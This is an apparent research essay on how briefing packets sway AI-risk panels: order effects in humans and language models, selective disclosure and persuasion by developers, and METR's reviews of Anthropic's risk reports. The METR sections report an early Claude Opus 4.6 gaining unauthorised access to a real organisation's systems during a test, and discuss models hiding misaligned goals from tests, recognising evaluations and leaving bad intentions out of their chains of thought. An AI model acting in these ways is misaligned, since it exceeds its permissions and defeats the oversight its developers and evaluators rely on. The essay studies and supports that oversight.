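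Studies also conflict on whether experience reduces order effects. In *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994), Messier and Tubbs found that audit experience reduced recency. But in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order affected experienced tax professionals and not inexperienced ones, while the client's preference affected only the inexperienced. Pietsch and Messier describe an experiment in which business students showed recency when they answered at the end, but auditors who knew the task did not. In another experiment they describe, experience did not help when there was a lot of information to absorb. This last result is the most relevant to AI risk panels, whose members may know the field well but face long, technical material.

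Effort seems to matter more. In the studies Pietsch and Messier review, recency shrank when people had to justify their judgments and disappeared when auditors had to document them. One study found recency in individuals but not in groups. A panel that discusses its estimates and writes down its reasons may therefore show less recency than these experiments imply. Pietsch and Messier hypothesize that time pressure could either increase or reduce recency.

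A study of soldiers suggests why the direction of the order effect varies. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman tested Patriot air defence officers, alone and in two-person teams, in an army simulator. The officers sometimes reached different conclusions when the same information came in a different order. They gave more weight to the earlier information when they could explain away the latest, and more weight to the latest when they couldn't. On this account, what matters most in a briefing packet is whether it gives readers an explanation for a bad result before they reach that result.

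### Language models as readers

Some organisers now use language models as panelists, and researchers have tested order effects more directly in these models than in human forecasters. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and ten experimental results, of which one was strong evidence for the hypothesis and the rest were neutral filler. They put the strong result in four different positions and compared the probability the model gave when that result came first with the average when it came later. They repeated this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields.

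Order had little effect on the two leading commercial models that Igoe and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable difference, and Claude Opus 5 gave odds about 6% lower when the strong result came first, a slight recency effect. The effect was largest in a model they had trained themselves, which gave odds about 26% higher when the strong result came first. This was also their most accurate model overall, so an accurate model can still be affected by order. Order changed the physicians' final odds by a factor of about 1.4, but the physicians read conflicting evidence, whereas the models' filler did not conflict with the strong result.

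Each model's bias toward the first position fell when it reasoned in writing before answering. This removed most of one model's primacy effect and turned another's small primacy effect into a small recency effect.

Other experiments give less reassuring results, and they differ on whether earlier or later evidence gets more weight. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found primacy, a bias toward what comes first, in Google's Gemma 4 across its test conditions, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold with changes such as the wording of the header. On an arithmetic test in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), every model gave more weight to later evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations in several orders and found that its final beliefs could differ, whereas a standard statistical method reached the same result every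 time.

None of these experiments involved rare catastrophes, but they suggest a problem for AI panels like Lorenz and Fritz's, in which all five panelists run on the same model. If that model gives early evidence too much weight, all five panelists probably do, and averaging their answers won't cancel the error. Varying the order of the evidence might reduce it. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), averaging a model's predictions over several orders of the same passages improved them, but the improvement was about ten times as large for one small model as for another.

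### What this implies for a packet

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of evidence given to a human panel on AI risk. We can therefore only infer how order affects a briefing packet from findings in other settings, and for some arrangements those findings support opposite predictions.

A briefing packet might contain an alarming test result, which alone would raise a panelist's estimate from 1% to 3%, and the developer's argument that the result is harmless, which alone would cut any estimate to a third of its value. In the belief-adjustment model, if the test comes first, the estimate rises to 3% and then falls back to 1%, the same as under Bayes' rule. If the argument comes first, the estimate falls to 0.33%. The test still adds about two percentage points, because the estimate's distance from 100% has barely changed. The panelist ends at 2.3%, more than twice as high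 as when the same evidence came in the other order.

This would make the last page the best place for a developer's argument. Anthropic's February risk report already puts its claims after its description of the AI models, although this is also a natural way to set out an argument. But the size of the effect is doubtful, because the physicians started at 67% and nobody seems to have tested the model of order effects near 1%. That model also assumes that an item adds a fixed number of percentage points to a small risk. Panelists who think in ratios would triple 0.33% and return to 1%, so the order would have no effect.

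A reassuring summary on the first page could have the opposite effect. Most panelists answer only after reading everything, and packets are usually long. Under the model, early items should count for more in these conditions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* describes one way this could happen. A person who is unsure what to believe starts with several views, drops some after the first evidence, and then uses later evidence to revise only the views that are left. A panelist who read "very low" on page one might discard the pessimistic views and never return to them. The Patriot results also suggest that an opening summary could have this effect if it explains in advance why a bad test result doesn't matter. But packets are also complex, and the investors gave more weight to later items even in a long series. An organiser can't tell from this evidence whether an opening summary would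 lower a panel's estimate, or by how much.

Recency effects are more likely when panelists give repeated estimates. For example, a panel that reviewed each new risk report would revise its estimate in steps, and the model would predict that it gives the latest report too much weight, especially if that report contradicts the one before. Asking for an estimate before revealing the developer's figure also splits one judgement into two, so the figure might count for more than it would in the middle of a packet.

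Earlier questions can affect later answers even when the packet contains no evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a survey in which answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore changed substantially with the order of the questions. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that this can be rational, because people who follow Bayes' rule can answer differently when the order changes if they believe the two questions are correlated. For example, someone who has just thought hard about one politician may feel they have learned something about his running mate.

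Questions about AI risk are correlated in this way. A panelist who has worked through cyberattacks, engineered viruses and loss of control may give a higher figure for catastrophe overall than one who answers the overall question first. The earlier answers could also act as anchors, because they are numbers. A panelist who has just given 62% for a lesser AI disaster, as LEAP's experts did, may then give a higher figure for the death of a tenth of humanity than one who answers that question first.

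Some of the cybersecurity experts suspected that the rising difficulty of the hacking puzzles had nudged their estimates upward. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of an order effect, but Murray and colleagues could not check it because every expert saw the puzzles in the same order.

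## How far can a developer move a panel without saying anything false?

A developer that chooses which true results to report can cut a panel's risk estimate by a factor of ten if the panelists mistake the selection for the full set. Panelists who allow for the selection are much harder to mislead, but their decisions can still favour the developer because it also chooses which tests to run.

### Five clean tests out of ten

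Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a new model and includes the results of five in the packet. All five are clean, meaning they found nothing dangerous. Each test comes out clean with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is safe, regardless of the other tests' results. Before reading the packet, the panel puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

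Panelists who think the developer ran only five tests will calculate that a dangerous model had a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of passing all five, while a safe model had a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Five clean results are about 19 times as likely from a safe model, so the panelists will lower their estimate of the odds of danger to about 1 to 170, or 0.6%.

Panelists who know that the developer picked the five results from ten should ask how often it would get at least five clean ones. It almost always would with a safe model, and 62% of the time with a dangerous one. The odds that the model is dangerous therefore fall only to 0.62 to 9, which gives an estimate of 6.5%, eleven times the other figure drawn from the same five pages.

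The more tests the developer runs, the less five clean ones are worth:

| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a dangerous model gives at least five clean results | Correct estimate after seeing five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 36% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 62% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 9.9% |

A single unreported test more than doubles the correct estimate. If the developer ran 20 tests, the five clean results are almost no evidence of safety, and the panel should stay close to its original 10%. Panelists can't correct for unreported tests without some idea of how many the developer ran, and a packet can leave that number out without saying anything false. Real tests also tend to share methods and miss the same problems. When they do, five clean results justify a smaller reduction in the estimate, even if the developer reported every test.

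### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 two economists argued that a wary audience can get a seller to reveal the whole truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Once buyers reason like this, the seller does best to state the true number.

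*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

In the ten-test example, this reasoning should raise the panel's estimate from 10% to 95%. A developer free to show all ten results would have shown a sixth clean one if it had one, so a developer that shows only five clean results must have had five failures. Exactly five clean results out of ten are 165 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

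Milgrom also covers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the best items, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When tests are pass or fail, the buyer learns nothing about the rest from that assumption, and the estimate is 6.5%. A rule limiting packets to five tests would therefore change the correct estimate based on the same five results from 95% to 6.5%.

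The argument for full disclosure rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the developer can't lie, that it can disclose its results at no expense, and that the panel knows which results it has. Milgrom calls this last assumption extreme, because it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The panel must also know which way the developer wants to move its estimate. Grossman's seller always wants a higher price, but an AI company may want the same model to look safe to regulators and powerful to investors, and a result that suggests dangerous abilities could help it with investors. Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument works only if the panelists follow the reasoning through and the developer expects them to.

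### Are real audiences wary enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and a second player had to respond. The first players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the second players to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, which AI risk panels lack.

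The closest experiment to the ten-test example is in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), who assigned 414 students to be senders or receivers. In each of 30 rounds, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds. In the yellow urn, 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender saw the urn and all the drawn balls, then could show the receiver some of them, up to a limit of one or three. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the stated probability was higher, and receivers earned more on average when it was accurate.

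Farina and colleagues varied how many balls the sender could choose from. When senders had only as many balls as they could show, they hid about a third of them. With 10 or 50 to choose from, they filled nearly every slot, mostly with good letters, so a rule requiring them to fill every slot would have changed little.

Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and they became more sceptical as the number rose. When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When they saw a single A from a sender who had drawn 50 balls, their average answer was 64%. This was too high, because 50 draws from the yellow urn almost always include an A. If every sender had shown the best ball available, the A would have been almost no evidence for the red urn, and the correct answer would have been about 50%. Some senders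 didn't show their best ball, so the correct answer was somewhat higher, but receivers in this condition still overestimated by 10 percentage points on average.

Across the conditions, receivers made roughly two thirds to four fifths of the correction needed to account for the senders' behaviour. If a panel in the ten-test example made two thirds of the correction from 0.6% to 6.5% on a log scale, it would stop at 2.9%, less than half the correct figure. This is only an illustration, since the students were judging even odds rather than small risks. They also had advantages a panel may lack, because they knew the number of draws and learned the truth after every round. Experienced forecasters might do better than students, but nobody appears to have tested them on this task.

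The pattern of errors fits a simple model in which some receivers allow fully for selection and the rest take whatever they see at face value. If panelists divide in the same way, a panel's median would depend heavily on the size of each group. It would be 0.6% if slightly more than half the panelists took what they saw at face value, and 6.5% if slightly fewer than half did.

People also fail to use what is disclosed about one subject to judge an omission about another. In an experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose one or two attributes. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute when the other was disclosed, so they disclosed more bad news. The receivers did not become more suspicious. A panel could make the same mistake if its packet reported tests of cyberattack skills in full but omitted biology.

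### Tests that may never have been run

Even a perfectly wary panel can't force full disclosure if it doesn't know whether the developer has a result to disclose. Milgrom suggested studying this case but didn't do so himself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used it to explain why company managers withhold forecasts that would affect the share price but not the company's earnings. His explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

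Suppose a panel whose estimate is 10% is waiting for the result of one test, of the same kind as before, and the packet doesn't mention it. If the developer certainly ran the test, the silence means that it failed, and the estimate should rise to 36%. If there was a 50% chance that the developer ran it, the estimate should rise to only 13%, and if there was a 20% chance, to 11%. So when the panel is unsure whether the test was run, a developer whose test failed gets a lower estimate by not reporting it. The panel reasons correctly throughout, but it can't tell failed tests from tests that were never run. Developers also gain from keeping their testing plans private, because a missing result raises the estimate less when the panel had less reason to expect the test.

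### Choosing the test and reporting it honestly

A developer that chooses which test to run can gain an advantage even if it reports every result. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper of that name. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) gives the example of a drug company that decides which animal tests to perform first.

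Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

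The same calculation works for a panel that has to clear an AI model for release. Suppose the panel puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% and clears models at 20% or below. With no test it refuses. The developer's best test always passes safe models and passes a share x of dangerous ones, with x as high as the panel's threshold allows:

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.2, so x = 0.58.

For 1,000 such models, the outcomes would be:

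| Test | Safe models cleared, out of 700 | Dangerous models cleared, out of 300 | Share of all models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Perfect | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Developer's choice | 700 | 175 | 87.5% |

The panel's beliefs are right on average. It thinks a model that passes the test has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and 175 of the 875 models that pass are dangerous. It is certain that a model that fails is dangerous, and every model that fails is. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two beliefs average 0.875 × 20% + 0.125 × 100% = 30%, which was the panel's estimate before the test. Its decisions still favour the developer, because the test brings as many models as possible just under the panel's threshold for clearing them. The panel gains nothing from the test by its own standards, since at 20% it is only just willing to clear a model.

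A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. If the panel starts at 2% and clears models at 1% or below, a perfect test leads to clearance 98% of the time. The developer's best test raises that to only 99%, but it does so by passing 49% of the dangerous models.

The developer needs to know the panel's starting estimate. If it designs the test for a panel at 30% but the panel is actually at 35%, a pass lowers the estimate only to 24%, which is too high for the panel to clear any model. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge and needs an investigation that works reasonably well whatever the judge believes. A developer in that position would need a more informative test. A test designed for a panel at 35% would pass 46% of dangerous models, and a panel at 30% would then clear 84% of all models instead of 87.5%.

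The panel needs to know how often the test misses dangerous models. If it believed that the test passed only 10% of them, it would read a pass as a 4% risk when the true figure was 20%. Nobody knows the miss rates of current AI safety tests very precisely, so a real panel could easily form wrong beliefs as well as make unfavourable decisions.

Much of the developer's advantage comes from the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion of this kind can't help a sender whose payoff rises or falls in proportion to the receiver's belief. So if a panel publishes only a probability, and the developer wants that probability to be as low as possible on average, no choice of honest test will help.

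Suppose an honest test lowers a panel's estimate from 1% to 0.1% nine times out of ten and raises it to 9.1% the other time. The average estimate after the test is still 1% when measured in percentage points, but it is 0.16% when measured on a log scale. A good test of a rare danger will usually lower the estimate, so a run of packets that each lower it doesn't by itself show that they are slanted.

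### Comparison, detail, timing and volume

A developer also chooses what to compare its model with. *Persuasion bias in science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2017) analyses a researcher who wants a treatment approved and can manipulate a randomised trial by choosing who enters it, who gets the treatment, or which outcomes to report. In a trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, a developer could recruit people who would gain little from AI, put the most able recruits in the comparison group, or report only the tasks on which AI made no difference. Each choice would make the model look less dangerous without any false numbers. In a laboratory version of this game, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

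*Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) shows that when a reader expects selection, it can make evidence more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, selection makes the evidence more accurate. Similarly, receivers in the urn experiment would have learned more from three balls chosen out of ten than from three out of three if they had read the evidence correctly, partly because a poor ball is stronger evidence when the sender had ten to choose from. The actual receivers learned about the same amount from both.

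A developer can also be vague. Grossman counts it as truthful to say that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce, and a rating such as "low" similarly covers a range of values. If a developer reports that "most" of its ten tests were clean, a panelist who takes this to mean any number from six to ten will estimate 4%, while one who reasons like Grossman's buyer will assume exactly six and estimate 67%. There can be good reasons to be brief. Farina and colleagues point to nutrition labels and bond ratings, which condense a lot of information for people with little time. They add that such summaries lose information and that somebody must be able to verify them.

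A developer that publishes every result as it arrives can still influence the panel by choosing when to stop testing. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite earlier work by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo on how a sender gains from controlling the flow of public information. Suppose the panel that starts at 30% and clears models at 20% sees results from the ordinary tests in the first example. If the first test is clean, the estimate falls to 19% and the developer stops. If it fails, the estimate rises to 68%, and the developer keeps testing until enough clean results bring it below 20%. With one test fixed in advance, the panel would clear 78% of models. If the developer is willing to test for as long as it takes, the panel clears about 86%, including more than half of the dangerous ones, even though every estimate along the way is correct.

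A developer can influence a panel by giving it more material than it has time to read. In Milgrom's example, a salesman shows only the best items because the buyer can't absorb the rest. A long packet can have the same effect without omitting anything. If panelists have time for five pages out of two hundred, whoever writes the summary and arranges the pages largely decides which five they read.

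Running more tests also gives the developer more to choose from. In the urn experiment, the correlation between receivers' answers and the true colour of the urn fell from 0.62 when senders chose three balls out of ten to 0.15 when they chose three out of fifty. Showing more of the evidence helps readers in the theory and in most of the experiment's comparisons, but Farina and colleagues warn that it could backfire if readers' attention is limited.

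### Innocent reasons for leaving things out

Developers also leave out evidence for reasons other than making a model look safe. A full account of a biological weapons test could help somebody build the weapon. A description of how a model behaved could reveal to competitors how the company trained it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explains why managers whose information includes trade secrets disclose selectively. A company about to release a model may also not have had time to finish the tests or write them up.

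If the developer had chosen the five tests for such a reason before it saw any results, the five clean results would be an unselected sample and 0.6% would be the right estimate. A panel will rarely know whether this happened. If, before seeing the results, it thought an innocent choice and deliberate selection were equally likely, its estimate should now be 4.4%. This is closer to 6.5% than to 0.6% because a developer that selects its results can nearly always find five clean ones, which is much more often than five tests chosen in advance would all come out clean.

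The argument for full disclosure holds only if disclosure does the developer no harm, so that bad news is the only reason to withhold a result. Once security is a believable reason, a developer hiding a failed test can give it too, and the panel sees the same blank passage whether or not that reason is true. A panel that treated every redaction as a sign of a failed test would be unfair to careful developers and might push them to publish things that should stay secret.

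Not everyone who can mislead an audience does so. When senders could choose which three of fifty balls to show, Farina and colleagues classified 17% of them as averse to deception. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. This cost them money, as they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who nearly always showed their best balls.

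## What have outside reviewers of AI risk reports been allowed to see?

A panel that reads a developer's published risk report usually can't tell what the company left out. A few outside reviewers have seen some of the missing material. They are evaluators, who test AI models and check arguments about them, rather than forecasting panels. They mostly say whether they agree with the developer's rating, without giving their own probability. Their reviews are still the closest real example of outsiders judging a developer's stated risk from material the developer supplied.

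METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. These were the terms, according to METR:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's power over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one structured staff interview | Could read it before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement |
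| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Could redact or veto it |
| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Private supplement, including the questions of a staff survey | Could redact or veto it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Could redact or veto it |
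| November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful acts a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. METR's main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch, though it thought this unlikely.

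Early on, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that its training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A panel that received a fixed packet and could not ask questions would have had only the original answer.

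METR had less success in checking what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so that it could spot misrepresentations. By the time it published, it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. Readers couldn't check those estimates either, because they were among the few redacted details that mattered to METR's conclusions.

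Anthropic made no changes to the review before publication, and METR says the company's right to read it did not affect the review's conclusions. But Anthropic did revise its own report in response to an earlier draft of the review. That draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because of those revisions.

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers the version Anthropic shared on 11 February. Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR's second review covers the version of 3 March. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from the second review. It recommends reading the first because it assesses the report as METR originally received it.

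An organiser also has to choose between these versions. A packet with the revised report and the second review would contain a better argument and fewer objections, even though the model was the same. The corrections are legitimate evidence if they fill real gaps, but the number of gaps in the first draft is also evidence of how carefully the developer worked on the parts nobody checked.

The private material eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR withdrew an objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with safety research than earlier models had. Details of how the model's training differed from its predecessor's led METR to conclude that good behaviour by the older model was not strong evidence about the new one. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological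 problems, and that the model had probably scored too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

METR again agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind the rating, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic hadn't examined this enough. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

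Anthropic did not use its veto. METR reworded one minor point that would have revealed too much about the model's training, and said the change didn't affect any major conclusion.

At least one relevant fact was missing from both versions because Anthropic did not yet know it. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed this one. The company came across it only in August, while preparing material for METR. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

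The incident doesn't contradict METR's remark about weeks of public use, because it happened in a test of an early version. It might not have changed the verdict, since the model had evidence that the target was fake. But a reviewer weighing examples of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 would surely have wanted to see it. In March, full access to a developer's files would not have been enough, because somebody also had to find the right transcripts among millions.

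### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) "very low". The concern is that an AI system able to do researchers' jobs could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including AI itself. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate to support the rating.

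The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%, so even if everyone ticked it, readers could not tell whether employees thought the chance was very small or almost even.

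The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs on whether to rule out a higher risk level. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label might anchor employees and lead them to understate what the model could do. METR knew about the wording only because Anthropic had shared the questions privately.

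Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even without pressure, the procedure was lopsided, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they too had misread the question or changed their minds. The follow-up could therefore lower the result but could hardly raise it.

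One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no in its summary, which METR treated as a significant error in its original review. METR dropped this objection from an updated review, which it wrote assuming that Anthropic would correct the text. As in March, METR tells readers to use the original review.

The survey form therefore influenced the 16 Anthropic employees in something like the way a briefing packet influences a forecasting panel. A panel that later saw only the developer's rating of "very low" would inherit any effect the form had on the employees' answers, with no way to correct for it.

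METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR said AI could greatly accelerate progress without full automation, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any risky field of science. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the evidence in the original report. This is the clearest statement in any of these reviews that different briefing materials would have led to a different verdict. However, METR is predicting its own response, and the forecasters' "what if" answers about biological risk suggest that people can be wrong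 about how they would respond to evidence.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was METR's own assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than a review of ratings the companies had already given. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.

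None of the four had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits after their comments. But each could redact or anonymise its private information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave the project silently at any time before it approved the release of its information.

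Because companies can withdraw silently, readers can't tell a company that left after seeing bad findings from one that never took part. A missing test result creates the same problem. The four companies METR names all stayed in, so this doesn't cast doubt on their results, but outsiders can't tell whether they are a selected group.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with AI companies affected the terms it offered and its later decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weakly supported claims is often good practice, but it makes a packet one-sided if weak claims that flatter a company are held to a lower standard.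 A reader commenting on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed Anthropic's ratings again in the autumn, in two reviews of different sections of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had no private data to compare with the internal report, so they had to judge Anthropic's argument largely on its own account of the evidence. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made small edits in response to feedback from the company's check, but changed none of their conclusions.

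Anthropic had already announced a more generous arrangement by the time this review appeared on 20 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. The same article quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioning that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

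On 14 October, METR published a statement of how it approaches such work. Readers don't see the evidence a company redacts, but under the transparency terms METR cites from that statement, it may tell them whether the company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and a review of the matching section of the August report. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

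*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

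Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but "less than two" is also true of 1.2. A panelist who read only the public version might reasonably have guessed 1.5 and assumed the margin was wide. The same panelist would have learned from the private version that the margin was about as small as the measurement could detect, or might not exist.

In its companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were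 very uncertain how to combine it.

This makes including the assessment in a briefing packet awkward. A panel loses little by reading a trustworthy summary when the evidence points clearly one way. But if experts who have seen all the evidence could interpret it differently, the summary includes a good deal of its writers' own judgement, and panelists who can't see the evidence have no basis for reaching a different view.

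### Did more access change the verdict?

METR's most serious disagreement about a threshold came after it had received extensive access. The reviews can't show whether the access led to the disagreement, because too many other things changed at the same time.

The best comparison is between METR's reviews of two sections on automated research, in May and November. In May it had a supplement and some correspondence, and accepted that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, full automation. In November it had far more data and thought that a threshold might have been crossed. But the second review covered newer, more capable models, and Anthropic had changed the threshold in between, as the contents page of its August report records. A reviewer with the same access both times might therefore still have reached these two different conclusions.

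The October and November reviews both cover the August report and appeared only 16 days apart. One review team had a single document and the other had extensive data. But they examined different sections about different dangers, so a difference between their verdicts could come from the subject rather than from their access.

Readers also cannot tell from the reviews whether Anthropic's ratings anchored METR. METR accepted the company's broad rating of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, sometimes while objecting to much of the argument for it. One would expect this if the ratings were right and the reports poorly argued, but also if reviewers started from "very low" and adjusted too little. METR had read the rating before it began each review, and no second team judged the same evidence without seeing the rating.

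The reviews show that an outside reviewer with a continuing relationship to a company will publish sharp criticism of it, even when the company holds a veto. They also show how much a one-line verdict leaves out. "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would accurately summarize the May review, but it would not tell a panelist that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

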